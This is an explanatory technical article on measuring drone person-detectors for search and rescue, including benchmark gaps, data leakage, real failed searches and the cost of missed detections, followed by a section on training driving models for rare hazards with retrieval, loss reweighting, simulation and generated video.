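A search usually begins with about an hour of planning. During that time a drone may photograph the area to make a rough map, which shows trails and changes in vegetation but rarely a person. Pilots then fly drones along roads and over open fields and water where the person is most likely to be, watching live video. If they don't find the person, the search leaders divide the area into sectors, and drones fly back and forth over each one with the camera pointing straight down.

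Murphy and Manzini estimate that such a survey produces between 1,000 and 50,000 images. Trained team members examine each image for a person or traces of a person, a job they call "squinting". At 30 seconds per image, 20,000 images would take one person about 167 hours. Squinters get tired and may not look at the whole image. When they find something, a ground team goes to the GPS position of the find.

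A detector is supposed to shorten this work by selecting the images that people should check. In the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, it flagged 1,377 of 18,759 images. But if people check only the flagged images, nobody will notice a person in one of the others.

How a team flies also affects what the detector can find. Murphy and Manzini recommend taking still photographs straight down from a steady height, with enough overlap that every point on the ground appears in at least two. They also recommend flying at midday, when shadows are shortest, but a team looking for someone who went missing in the evening cannot wait until noon.

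### What the standard test images leave out

Most published results come from two image datasets, HERIDAL and SARD. HERIDAL contains high-altitude photographs of wilderness in which a person occupies a tiny part of the frame. SARD contains video frames, filmed from a lower altitude, of actors playing injured or lost people. Both were recorded on calm, clear days, so a high score on either shows how a detector performs when searching is easiest.

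Detection depends on how large people appear in the images as well as on the weather. People in the HERIDAL images average about 64 pixels across, and a detector trained on them works best when people in the search images are about that size. In the Wu-Murad search, pilots flew high over riverbeds and farmland but below the treetops in dense forest, so the size of people in the images varied greatly between flights.

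Thermal collections have a similar gap. *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,988 test images from real operations and from exercises with rescue organizations. People in these images average 2% of the image height, or about 10 pixels, compared with 6.8%, or about 35 pixels, in WiSARD, an earlier collection made for wilderness search. A detector can therefore do well on WiSARD without having to find people as small as those in a real search.

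Warm ground can also make people harder to find with a thermal camera, which works in the dark but needs a difference in temperature between a person and their surroundings. That difference is usually greatest in the morning and evening. In one summer scene that Büttner and colleagues show, temperatures ranged from 14.5 to 46 °C, so some surfaces were hotter than a human body.

### AegisBench and the collapse in low light

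*AegisBench*, published in November 2026, measures how much detectors' performance drops when conditions worsen. Vinaykumar and Kamasani altered the HERIDAL and SARD test images to simulate nine effects of floods, wildfires, storms and earthquakes, each at three strengths, for a total of 28 conditions including the unaltered images. They ran three detectors with very different designs (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR) on both datasets under every condition, which produced 168 results.

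Each detector's confidence threshold was chosen on clear images and then kept fixed, because a search team cannot know before takeoff which setting would work best in the smoke or darkness ahead.

The table shows the range of recall across the three detectors at the greatest strength of each effect.

| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
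| Standing floodwater | 33–47% | 46–50% |
| Muddy water | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Firelit haze | 9–40% | 10–41% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0.3–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

On SARD, the heaviest rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11% from its clear-weather level, and low light reduced it to zero. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so it measures only part of the effect of glare. Under the strongest glare, Faster R-CNN still found 63% of the people in SARD, but its false alarms rose from 33 to 655.

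The rain and blur results don't show that flying higher makes a detector more fragile, because the software scaled these effects to the size of the image. At full strength it smeared HERIDAL images across 100 pixels and SARD images across 16, although most people in both collections are of similar size in pixels. A person in HERIDAL was therefore blurred several times as much. Recall under blur or rain means little unless the tester also reports how large people are in the images.

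The low-light result is more robust. The strongest setting leaves 4.5% of the original light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to a dim dusk rather than full darkness. A score that covers all possible thresholds also fell to 0.01 or less, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the zeros. Two more training runs of YOLOv11 on SARD also ended at zero.

Some of the loss comes from the detectors rather than the camera. With a third of the light left, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in HERIDAL and RT-DETR found none, so the images still contained information that RT-DETR missed. At the strongest setting, it is less clear how much a better detector could recover.

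The few detections that remained in poor light were still mostly centred on people. An operator would therefore see fewer detections, and eventually none, without misplaced boxes or other errors that might reveal the problem.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked the simulation against real darkness by running the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on 300 drone photographs taken at dusk or night. It found 2 of 759 people. This agrees with the simulated result, but the photographs show lit city streets, where people look different from SARD's actors. The detector might have done badly on those streets by day too, and without a daytime comparison the test can't show how much of the failure was due to darkness.

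They then retrained the SARD detectors with copies of the training images darkened only at the two milder settings, and tested the detectors on images darkened at the strongest setting.

| Detector | Recall in the strongest low light, before | After | Average change in the 24 conditions with other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 12.1% | +3.7 points |
| RT-DETR | 0% | 5.9% | −4.3 points |
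| YOLOv11 | 0% | 18.8% | −1.9 points |

The gain shows that part of the problem was a gap in the training data. But even the best detector still missed four people in five, and RT-DETR got worse in most other conditions. On the real night photographs, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people, up from 2 before retraining. Reporting only the simulated result would have greatly overstated the improvement in real darkness.

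The simulated effects come from optical models of haze, rain and darkness, and nobody has matched their strengths to measurements from real disasters. The tests also apply them one at a time, whereas a flood at night combines darkness, rain and muddy water. The percentages therefore can't forecast recall on a particular mission, but they are good evidence that recall measured on a clear day is a poor estimate of recall at dusk. All the tests ran on a single consumer graphics card, and the software is public, so a rescue agency could repeat the tests on a detector it is thinking of buying.

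### When test images leak into training

Even a daylight score can be too high if the test images are nearly the same as the training images, a problem developers call leakage. A drone filming a hillside takes many almost identical frames. If a developer splits them at random between the training and test sets, the same rock, shadow and person can appear in both, and the detector can score well by recognizing a scene it was trained on.

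*WIT-UAS* (2023) presents a collection of thermal images from wildfires. It took one frame per second of video, divided the images into groups of ten, and randomly assigned one or two from each group to validation or testing and the rest to training. If the groups follow the order of filming, nearly every test image has a training image taken a second or two earlier or later.

Venkat and Anjali tried to measure the effect on HIT-UAV, a thermal image dataset with 12,312 labeled people. From the frame numbers, they inferred that the dataset consists of 39 continuous recordings, all of which contribute frames to both the published training and test sets. Their small detector found 32.7% of people on that split and 12.3% when they held out whole recordings for testing.

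The comparison is exploratory because the researchers had chosen some settings using frames from recordings they later held out, and they could not check the inferred recordings against flight logs. Some of the drop may also come from the difficulty of new scenes rather than from leakage. But a search drone always flies over new scenes, so the lower figure is more useful. The comparison may even understate the gap, because the detector raised 0.18 false alarms per frame on the held-out recordings and 0.11 on the published split. A stricter threshold to equalize these rates would have lowered the 12.3% further.

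In one modified release of HERIDAL, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images were exact duplicates of training images. Removing the duplicates changed their results by less than one percentage point, because they had already held out whole locations for testing. They make no claim about other releases. If the release used for *AegisBench* also contains these duplicates, the paper's clear-weather recall on HERIDAL is too high, but duplicates cannot explain a fall in recall to zero.

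### False alarms in new places

A developer who splits the images properly still has to choose a threshold that works at new locations. In Venkat and Anjali's tests on HERIDAL, the standard detector that overshot its false-alarm target was YOLO11n, which produced up to 3.08 false alarms per frame at new locations against a target of one. A different kind of rock or a change in vegetation can be enough to make a threshold unsuitable.

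They tested a remedy that splits the work between the drone and a computer on the ground. The drone runs the small detector and sends the 16 highest-scoring patches of each frame by radio, and a larger model on the ground scores them again. The patches take up 154 kilobytes per frame, or about 2.5 megabits per second for each drone at two frames per second.

Venkat and Anjali raised recall from 44.9% to 53.7%, at a target of 0.5 false alarms per frame, by replacing YOLO11n's own scores with the ground model's scores for the same patches. The 95% interval for this 8.8-point gain was 2.4 to 12.5 points. A copy of the ground model trained on scrambled labels reached only 6.6% recall, so the gain came from what the model had learned about people, not from the extra processing.

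About half of the gain came from one location, which contains 1,312 of the 3,091 people in the test. Average false alarms fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per frame, but they fell at only six of the 15 locations, so the reduction may be due to chance. The ground model can find only people who appear in the patches it receives. The 16 patches sent contain the person in 71% of cases, compared with 81% for all of the small detector's output.

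Even 0.64 false alarms per frame is a lot for an operator. At two frames per second, that is about 77 a minute, though many would be repeated detections of the same rock. A practical system would have to merge the repeated detections of each object into one alert, and the number of separate alerts per minute would better measure the operator's workload.

Venkat and Anjali also flew a drone over volunteers at a site new to all the models. In footage from 117 metres, the best setting put a walker dressed in red among the top 16 detections in 92% of frames. A motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, filmed from 60 to 117 metres, ranked in the top 16 in at most 7.5% of frames. A bright vest raised the figure to 95% or more at 60 and 90 metres, but only to 33% at 117. There were few clips, and the person's posture and surroundings changed along with the height, so the cause of these differences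 is unclear. Still, the results suggest that a test with walking volunteers in hiking jackets will overestimate how well a drone finds an injured person lying still.

### Two searches that failed

The search for Wu-Murad is the best-known field test of a detector, but its outcome is not evidence that the detector missed her, because she may not have been in any of the 18,759 images. In September 2024, a fisherman found her backpack and a shoe near a stream. CBS News' *Connecticut woman's remains found over 2 years after she went missing* (2025) reports that the stream was on a different trail from the one her family believed she was hiking. A member of the original American search team later found remains nearby, and a DNA test identified them as hers in May 2025.

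Better evidence is that the detector often missed members of the search team who were in plain view. Manzini and Murphy also tried an older technique that detects unusual colours instead of people. It selected 5,234 images, none of which was worth passing on to the search teams.

The backpack also shows why a search system should look for belongings as well as people. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* introduces a collection of 31,897 images for finding clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags that are no longer on a person.

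German police carried out a larger search in April 2025 for a man suspected of killing a family in the village of Weitefeld. He had apparently fled into a forest, and three weeks of searching on the ground and from the air had failed to find him. A crewed research aircraft then took 30,454 colour photographs of part of the area, at about 4 centimetres of ground per pixel. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes how 160 volunteers examined 10,659 of the photographs, helped by software that marked unusual colours. The volunteers reported 405 objects or possible shelters. Police checked the 238 that seemed relevant but did not find the man at any of them.

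His body appeared in August, about 200 metres from where the planned flight had ended. Heavy rain had washed it out of an underground concrete pipe. He had died inside the pipe, so no detector could have found him in the photographs.

The 405 finds are still useful for testing because the police recorded what each one turned out to be. Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues ran several automatic methods on the images, and all performed poorly. Venkat and Anjali report that fewer than 3.5% of the anomaly detectors' detections were correct, and that a trained YOLOv12 detector failed. The volunteers could use context that the software lacked. For example, a tree stump that looks odd by itself is normal in a forest full of stumps.

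Both cases show a limit of recall. A test collection contains only people whom someone could see well enough to label, so recall measured on it leaves out anyone under a tree, in a pipe or outside the photographed area. Suppose half the people in a wooded sector are visible from above and the detector finds 80% of those. The search then has a 40% chance of finding someone who is there, but planners who used the detector's recall would assume 80%.

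### Finding people under trees

A team at Johannes Kepler University in Austria has had more success in forests with airborne optical sectioning, which combines thermal images taken from many points along a drone's flight path. Software lines the images up at ground level and averages them. Because the drone moves, a branch covers a different patch of ground in each image and blurs away, while a person lying still stays in the same place and stands out as a warm shape.

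If each image has a 10% chance of showing a given point through a gap in the leaves, and the gaps are independent, thirty images have a 96% chance of showing that point at least once. Running an ordinary detector on each image separately would work less well, because each image shows only fragments of the person. *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* adds that the gaps are too random for a neural network to learn what a partly hidden person looks like.

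Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 93%. The following year they tested a drone that flew and analysed its images autonomously. According to Venkat and Anjali's summary, the drone found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments and raised one false alert on flights along planned paths. With a sample of 42 people, the true recall could plausibly be from 78% to 96%.

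The tests covered a narrow range of conditions. The drone flew at about 35 metres and 1 metre per second, the people stayed still and were warmer than their surroundings, and the software needed the camera's exact position for every image. Eight flights covered about 6 hectares. At that rate, the 10 square kilometres that the German volunteers examined would take more than 1,300 flights. Kurmi, Schedl and Bimber (2022) raised the possible speed to 10 metres per second in *Combined person classification with airborne optical sectioning*, making larger searches more realistic. For now, the method suits a small patch of forest where searchers already have reason to look. It would not help find someone who died days earlier and is no longer warm.

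### What a silent miss costs

The earlier calculation for a hiker in one of two valleys works for any sector. If the sector holds the missing person with probability p, and the drone would find a person there with probability r, then after an empty search the probability falls to:

p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.4 and an assumed recall of 0.8, the result is 0.08 / 0.68, or about 0.12. But if it is dusk and the true recall is zero, the flight provided no information, so the probability should stay at 0.4.

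Suppose two other sectors each have a 0.3 probability of containing the person, and a ground team needs six hours to search any of the three thoroughly. Without the drone, the team would start with the most likely sector, which is the one the drone flew over. After the drone finds no one there, planners put each of the other two at 0.44 and send the team to those first. If the person is in the sector the drone flew over, the team finishes searching it after 18 hours instead of six. If the drone instead mistakes a rock for a person, the team might spend an hour walking to check it.

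Averaged over all three sectors, the delay is only 1.2 hours, because the team reaches the other two sooner. But the person the drone missed waits an extra 12 hours, which could be fatal on a cold night. The outcome is worse still if the planners consider 0.12 low enough to skip the sector altogether.

An experiment in Croatia shows that planners can badly misjudge recall even without such a dramatic failure. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues, 2025) describes drone flights over a mountain where 78 volunteers were looking for hidden markers. Software steered each drone towards places where people probably remained undetected, using recall figures from a trial with 28 people three months earlier.

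The day of the main experiment was unexpectedly foggy. In images where each pixel covered 2 to 2.5 centimetres of ground, recall was 68% in one mission and 37% in another, down from 95% in the earlier trial. If the probability that a person is in the area starts at 0.4, a search that finds no one should lower it to 0.03 with 95% recall, but only to 0.30 with 37% recall.

Besides the difference in fog, the people in the earlier trial had mostly walked along the same path, which gave the detector less varied scenes. The mission with the lowest recall also used a different drone and camera. Dumenčić and colleagues consider their search model sound because predicted and actual finds rose at a similar pace in the first flight. That is encouraging for the steering method, but recall in the later flights shows that the method's inputs can go out of date in a day.

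Repeating the flight may not help, because a person whose dark clothing hides them from the detector at dusk will still be wearing it on the next pass. The second flight adds much information only if something relevant changes, such as the light, the angle or the sensor. If each flight independently had a recall of 0.8, two empty flights would lower the probability that the person is in the searched area from 0.4 to 0.03, but the probability would fall less if both flights were likely to miss the person for the same reason.

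### Damage maps and casualty assessment

Models that map damage after a disaster also have to work in places that were not in their training data. They typically grade the damage to each building by comparing images from before and after the event, so that responders know where to go first. The widely used xBD dataset contains satellite images of 19 disasters, but its standard test images come from the same disasters as its training images. In *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, Benson and Ecker (2020) instead tested models on disasters that were absent from the training data, and performance fell substantially.

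Murphy and Manzini's group, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), used a model for drone images in the response to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. The model graded 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. These figures show how fast such a system can work in a real emergency, but they don't measure its accuracy.

Accuracy is hard to establish because the labels are uncertain. The group compared labels based on satellite and drone images taken after three earlier hurricanes, and the two sets disagreed for 29% of 15,814 buildings. A model can therefore closely match satellite labels and still miss damage visible from a drone. A damaged building marked as intact is another error that goes unnoticed, because nobody has a reason to check the building.

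The main public test of automated casualty assessment is the Triage Challenge, run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Teams send drones and ground robots into staged disasters to locate casualties and judge their injuries and vital signs without touching them. A system's score should include the casualties it never reached. If a robot finds 80% of the casualties and assesses 90% of those correctly, it has correctly assessed 72% of all casualties. Staging limits the test, because a healthy actor can lie still and wear false wounds but cannot produce the pulse of someone who has lost a lot of blood.

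### How to run a sound test

A rescue team that wants to know how its detector will perform should split its images by location before training, using each location for only one of training, validation or testing. Venkat and Anjali did this with HERIDAL by dividing its 15 locations into three groups and testing on each group in turn, each time setting aside one other location to set the threshold. The team should also search for duplicate files, since a location can appear under two names, as two did in the release Venkat and Anjali examined.

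Next, the team decides how many false alarms its operators can handle and sets the threshold on the validation locations to match. It then keeps that threshold and reports both recall and false alarms at the test locations. Recall depends on the threshold. The detector in the Wu-Murad search has a published recall of 84% at a threshold of 0.5, but Manzini and Murphy used 0.6 on the search images, so that figure does not describe the detector as they ran it.

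The team then repeats the measurement for each condition it expects to fly in. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend reporting recall and precision separately for night, smoke, dust, floodwater and rain, along with a score that does not depend on the threshold and the typical size of a person in pixels. Simulated conditions can show where a detector is likely to fail, but it is worth confirming any fix on real images, because the improvement described earlier disappeared on real night photographs.

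Finally, the test should include people whom the camera may not be able to see. The team can place volunteers or dummies at recorded positions, some of them motionless, in dull clothes and under trees, and fly the same pattern as in a real search. It then calculates the share of all the people and dummies it placed that the system detected, including in the total those who do not appear in any image. This gives planners the probability they need, because it reflects both whether the camera can see a person and whether the detector recognizes them.

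Such a trial can be small and still useful if the team takes its uncertainty into account. Suppose the team places 20 people at dusk and the system finds 10. The true chance of finding someone could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If a sector had a 0.4 probability of containing the missing person and a dusk flight over it finds no one, the probability falls to between 0.17 and 0.32. Using the daylight detection rate would give 0.12.

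## Training on dangers that are scarce in the data

Once a team knows which dangers its model misses, it can try to add examples of them to the training data. It would normally search its old recordings first, because real examples don't need to be checked for realism and no new driving is required.

### Finding rare scenes in existing recordings

A fleet records far more video than people can label, and uploading all of it would cost too much. Engineers therefore write triggers, which are conditions that make a car save and upload a clip. Typical triggers are hard braking, a request for remote assistance, or conflicting camera and lidar detections of something in the road. A trigger takes little compute but catches only events that cause some reaction. If the camera model misses a person at the roadside and the car drives past without incident, no trigger fires. Running a larger, slower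 model over a random sample of recordings can find some of these misses.

Engineers can also search stored footage with an example image or a text description. Both rely on a model that converts images into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the content is similar. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, converts text and images into embeddings that can be compared with each other, so an engineer can type "dog" and rank millions of frames by how well they match. The SearchAD benchmark showed that such searches do badly on small objects.

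Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?*, address this by searching cut-outs of unusual objects instead of whole frames. They imagine that a car has hit a dog and investigators want every earlier encounter with one. First, a segmentation model gives each pixel a score q for each class it knows. The method then calculates how unusual the pixel is:

anomaly score = −Σ tanh(q) over all known classes

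The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as q grows. A pixel with a score of 1 for "road" and 0 for every other class gets a value of −0.76, while a pixel that fits no class gets a value near 0, the maximum. The method keeps unusual regions that lie on the road, removes likely false alarms with a small classifier, and tracks each remaining object from frame to frame. CLIP compares every cut-out of the object with the text query, and the best match determines the rank of the whole sequence. If a dog is clearly visible at close range in one frame, the search therefore also returns the earlier frames in which it was far away and hard to make out. Those frames are especially useful for training because a car needs to recognize the dog while there is still time to stop.

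The researchers scored the search by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect ranking. It reached 52.4% on one set of 20 real videos, 58.8% on another 44, and 37.5% on 26 simulated ones. Many false finds were objects on the sidewalk, and giving the method the exact outline of the road raised the first score to 65.0%. Without the false-alarm classifier, that score fell to 24.3%. All these videos were made to show obstacles. A much larger share of the finds would be false in a fleet's archive, where the road is nearly always clear. The method also can't retrieve an object that the segmentation model misclassifies as something ordinary.

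Searching driving logs can't turn up dangers that the cars never recorded. *M4World* (2026), a paper on generating driving video, reports fewer than five clips of trucks carrying large trees in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. The branches hide almost the whole truck when it is seen from behind.

### Making rare examples count for more

Five images in a million barely affect the average loss. A team can give such images more influence by showing them to the network more often (oversampling) or by multiplying their loss (reweighting). On average, repeating an image ten times has the same effect as multiplying its loss by ten. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses both methods. It repeats clips of turns five times so that straight driving does not dominate, and gives extra weight to the parts of each image that contain other road users.

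Focal loss, which Facebook researchers introduced in 2017, sets the weights automatically. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the loss is:

−(1 − p)^g × log p

With g = 0, this is the ordinary classification loss. With g = 2, an example predicted at p = 0.1 has a weighting factor of 0.9², or 0.81, and one predicted at p = 0.9 has a factor of 0.1², or 0.01, so the harder example is weighted 81 times as heavily. Its loss was already about 22 times as large because of the logarithm, so its weighted loss is about 1,770 times as large.

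Focal loss gives more weight to examples that are hard for the model, which are not always the rare ones. A mislabelled image stays hard and keeps a large weight for as long as the model classifies it correctly, because the prediction disagrees with the label. Rare images that the network has memorized get almost no weight because their p approaches 1, even if the model would fail on the next such scene.

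Memorization is the main danger when examples are few. For five images to make up 10% of the training examples alongside a million others, a team would have to repeat each one about 22,000 times. The network can then reduce its loss by memorizing background details, such as the bridge behind one truck. To limit this, a team can vary the images at each repetition, mix in plenty of ordinary ones, and train only a small number of parameters. *M4World* adapted a video generator to a rare object by mixing in an equal number of ordinary clips and training only a small set of added parameters. It warns that training all the parameters on a few clips can make the generator's output less varied and harder to control.

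Oversampling also distorts a model's confidence. Suppose that one in every 1,000 stretches of water that look alike is too deep to cross. If the team shows the deep ones 100 times as often, the training data contains 100 deep stretches for every 999 crossable ones, and the model learns to estimate a 9% chance that such water is too deep. A planner that stops for anything above 2%, as in the earlier flood example, would then stop at every stretch that looks like this. The team can correct this by dividing the model's odds by 100 before the planner uses them.

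### Altered images, inserted objects and simulators

When a team runs out of real examples, it can make some. Image augmentation alters existing images during training, for instance by mirroring, darkening or blurring them. This takes almost no extra work, and the labels remain usable. But it mainly helps with covariate shift, since darkening a picture of a dry road doesn't make the road flooded. Even for covariate shift, the improvement may not extend to real conditions. Rescue detectors retrained on darkened images, for example, improved on simulated darkness but hardly at all on real night photographs.

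A team can add a kind of object missing from its training images by cutting an example out of another photograph and pasting it in. Nobody has to label the pasted object, because its position is known exactly. However, the network may learn to recognize sharp edges and missing shadows instead of the object. Pasting in ordinary objects too helps, because artificial edges then no longer indicate the rare class. *Strategies Towards Reliable Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (Gasperini, 2024) proposes adversarial augmentation, which chooses plausible alterations that confuse the model.

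A simulator builds the whole scene in 3D, with exact labels for every object. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a simulated dataset of emergency vehicles, sudden cut-ins, poor visibility and pedestrians who cross in unusual ways. An earlier NVIDIA paper, *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), reports that simulators' images often don't look real and that each rare scene takes a lot of engineering. Software can also reconstruct a 3D scene from a recorded drive. The result looks more realistic, but the picture degrades when the virtual car leaves the recorded route, and the weather is hard to change.

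### Generated video and the missing crashes

A world model is a network that generates what the car's sensors would record next, given the current scene and the car's planned actions. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large, varied collection of video. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data, and engineers can change the scene with a written instruction. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a suburban street under floodwater with furniture floating in it.

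Waymo says such simulations prepare its cars for rare situations, but it has published no measurement of the effect. Two months after the announcement, one of its cars detected floodwater in San Antonio but kept driving. The simulated floods may not have been to blame, but Waymo's ability to simulate a flood is not evidence that its cars will respond correctly to a real one.

Generated video can look realistic and still show the wrong outcome. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* argues that driving datasets contain almost no crashes, because the people who record them avoid crashing, and that world models trained on them learn that dangerous situations end well. The researchers tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes that all ended in a collision. They gave each model the view half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. Vista generated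 a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In the other videos, the car slowed down or stopped despite the path the model had been given, or the other vehicle kept pace, changed course or vanished.

The researchers then trained a model on ordinary driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes. It generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also showed a collision in 8% of 50 dashcam clips that had ended safely, compared with 2% for the other two models, so it did not just predict a crash whenever it saw dashcam footage. The comparison favours the new model, because its training clips and the test scenes came from the same accident collection. But half a second before impact, the other two should have been able to predict the crash without training on that collection.

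The error matters when a planner uses a world model to compare actions. In six trials with a research van and a pedestrian dummy, the researchers used the generated futures to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the model trained on crashes led to braking at all 30 decision points, while Vista led to braking at only 9. Before the dummy moved, the crash-trained model led to unnecessary braking at 10% of decision points. A planner trained inside a model like Vista could learn that driving towards a pedestrian is safe.

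### Does practice on generated danger help with real danger?

A convincing test uses real scenes that are in neither the detector's nor the generator's training data. It also compares generated data with simpler alternatives. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* comes close to this standard for bad weather. Its generator keeps the road layout and vehicle positions from a real drive but makes the scene foggy, snowy or dark, so the original labels still apply. The researchers trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips and tested it on 2,800 others. The table gives the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

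| Test clips | Real data only | With ordinary augmentation | With generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.564 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.500 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.573 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.563 | 0.575 |

The generated clips helped in every condition, but ordinary augmentation achieved about half of the gain with almost no extra resources. The benefit in fog fell from 9.4% with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000. Too much generated data could also do harm. In one vehicle-detection test, adding half as many generated clips as real ones raised the overall score from 0.446 to 0.459, while adding an equal number lowered it to 0.439.

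Targeted clips were more efficient. The researchers added a few thousand generated variations of scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and sharp left turns. These clips made up at most 2% of the training set. The error in the predicted path fell by 11% in scenes with pedestrians and cyclists and barely changed overall.

The most dramatic result for a rare object comes from *M4World*, which adapted its generator to the few clips it had of trucks carrying trees and produced 500 new ones. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of such trucks, and adding the generated clips raised this to 69.7%. Its average precision on ordinary objects stayed the same. However, the test had only 99 labeled boxes, which probably show a handful of trucks, perhaps the same ones the generator had learned from. *M4World* also doesn't report a comparison with simply repeating the real clips. The result is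 good evidence that the detector lacked examples, but weaker evidence that it would recognize a new truck of this kind.

Another approach generates only part of the scene. Dashcams record many rare events, but a driving model that uses several cameras cannot train on a single front view. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate the car's movement from the front video and generate the missing side views. The dangerous event is real, so it is less likely to be implausible. They fine-tuned NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 on such clips and tested it in a simulator built from real drives. Its collision rate in rare events fell from 58.8% to zero, whether the side views were real or generated.

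Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen drives alone appears to have cut the collision rate to 11.1%, so the improvement did not come only from rare scenes. The published rates match fractions of 17 or 18 events, so one collision more or less would change them by almost six percentage points.

Liu and colleagues then added clips based on Waymo's footage of rare scenes. Scores improved for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones, but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 at complex intersections. The researchers attribute this drop to Waymo's footage having too few intersections where people or cones direct traffic. They conclude that adding more data is not enough unless it matches the danger the team wants to fix.

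The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a generator used to produce dangerous scenes may produce impossible ones, so better results on its scenes may not reduce real risk. It adds that the field has no standard way to measure whether generated scenes are realistic, cover the rare cases or make driving safer. The measurements published so far support using generated data for bad weather and for particular objects a team has identified, but they don't show that a car can handle a danger just because its developer can simulate it.

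### Borrowing knowledge from outside driving

Dangers missing from driving footage, such as flooded roads, may appear in thousands of news photographs. Many teams therefore start from a large vision model pretrained on images from the internet and train it further on driving footage. This usually takes fewer examples of each rare object than training from scratch. However, the larger network may be too slow for the car's computer, and further training on ordinary drives may erase some of what the model learned in pretraining. Freezing the pretrained part prevents this loss but also keeps that part from adapting to the car's cameras.

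Vision-language-action models also use knowledge expressed in words. In principle, such a model can infer that it should stop because cones block the lane and a worker is waving, even if that combination was not in its training data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 rare scenes, including accidents, construction zones, road closures and bad weather. It scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert, with 4 for a path that is safe but ignores the route instruction.

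| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Older end-to-end | 3.29 |
| DMAD | Older end-to-end | 3.52 |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning, for driving | 3.13 |
| OneVL | Reasoning, for driving | 3.91 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning, for driving | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Reasoning, for driving | 5.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.05 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.18 |

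The general-purpose models had no special training for driving, yet all three beat both older driving systems. This is strong evidence that outside knowledge helps, although unfamiliar cameras also put the older systems at a disadvantage. The best score is still only about half the maximum.

The written reasoning does not explain the advantage. Alpamayo 2 carried out all its stated actions in only 14% of the scenes. When Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning from the part that plans the path, the model's score rose slightly, to 5.10. Making the reasoning nonsensical only moderately changed the paths of both Alpamayo models. A simple program that carried out the stated actions produced better paths than eight of the ten reasoning models tested, but worse paths than the two Alpamayo models.

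Reasoning can also mislead a planner. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* shows a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should change lanes where no lane change was possible, then steered off the recorded path. The paper's remedy is to compute each step of the plan with and without the reasoning and combine the two:

step = step without reasoning + w × (step with reasoning − step without reasoning)

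With w = 0 the model's reasoning has no effect on its output, and with w = 1 the model behaves as originally trained. A small controller sets w at each step. In closed-loop simulation, the model passed 243 of 300 scenes without its reasoning, 252 with it and 262 with the controller. It had 21 at-fault collisions without its reasoning, 13 with it and 7 with the controller.

This qualifies the finding of Wagner and colleagues, who used recordings in which other road users did not react. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, removing the reasoning also slightly improved Alpamayo 1.5's paths on recordings, but it led to more collisions when the model's actions affected what happened next. Each scene was run only once, so chance could account for some of that difference. Still, a team shouldn't remove the reasoning based on open-loop scores alone.

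### Will more data and larger models be enough?

Many developers expect the gap to keep closing as models and datasets grow. Waymo, for example, argues that Genie 3's broad knowledge lets it explore situations its fleet has never encountered. The best evidence for this view is that models improve on rare scenes even without training on those particular scenes. General-purpose models beat older driving systems, and training on ordinary drives seems to have prevented most of Alpamayo R1's simulated collisions.

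More driving data also gives steady gains, but each further gain takes much more data. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, increasing the number of real clips from 30,000 to 135,000 reduced the average path error from 1.307 to 1.026. If that trend continued, halving the error from there would take about 75 times as many clips. Because this error is an average, it could fall without any progress on the rarest dangers.

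Koopman argues, by contrast, that fixing surprises one at a time may never make a car safe. The detector's results on trucks carrying trees support his argument. The 50,000 real clips contained plenty of ordinary trucks, but the detector still missed almost all the trucks loaded with branches. Waymo's cars have also repeatedly entered closed lanes, which may be another example.

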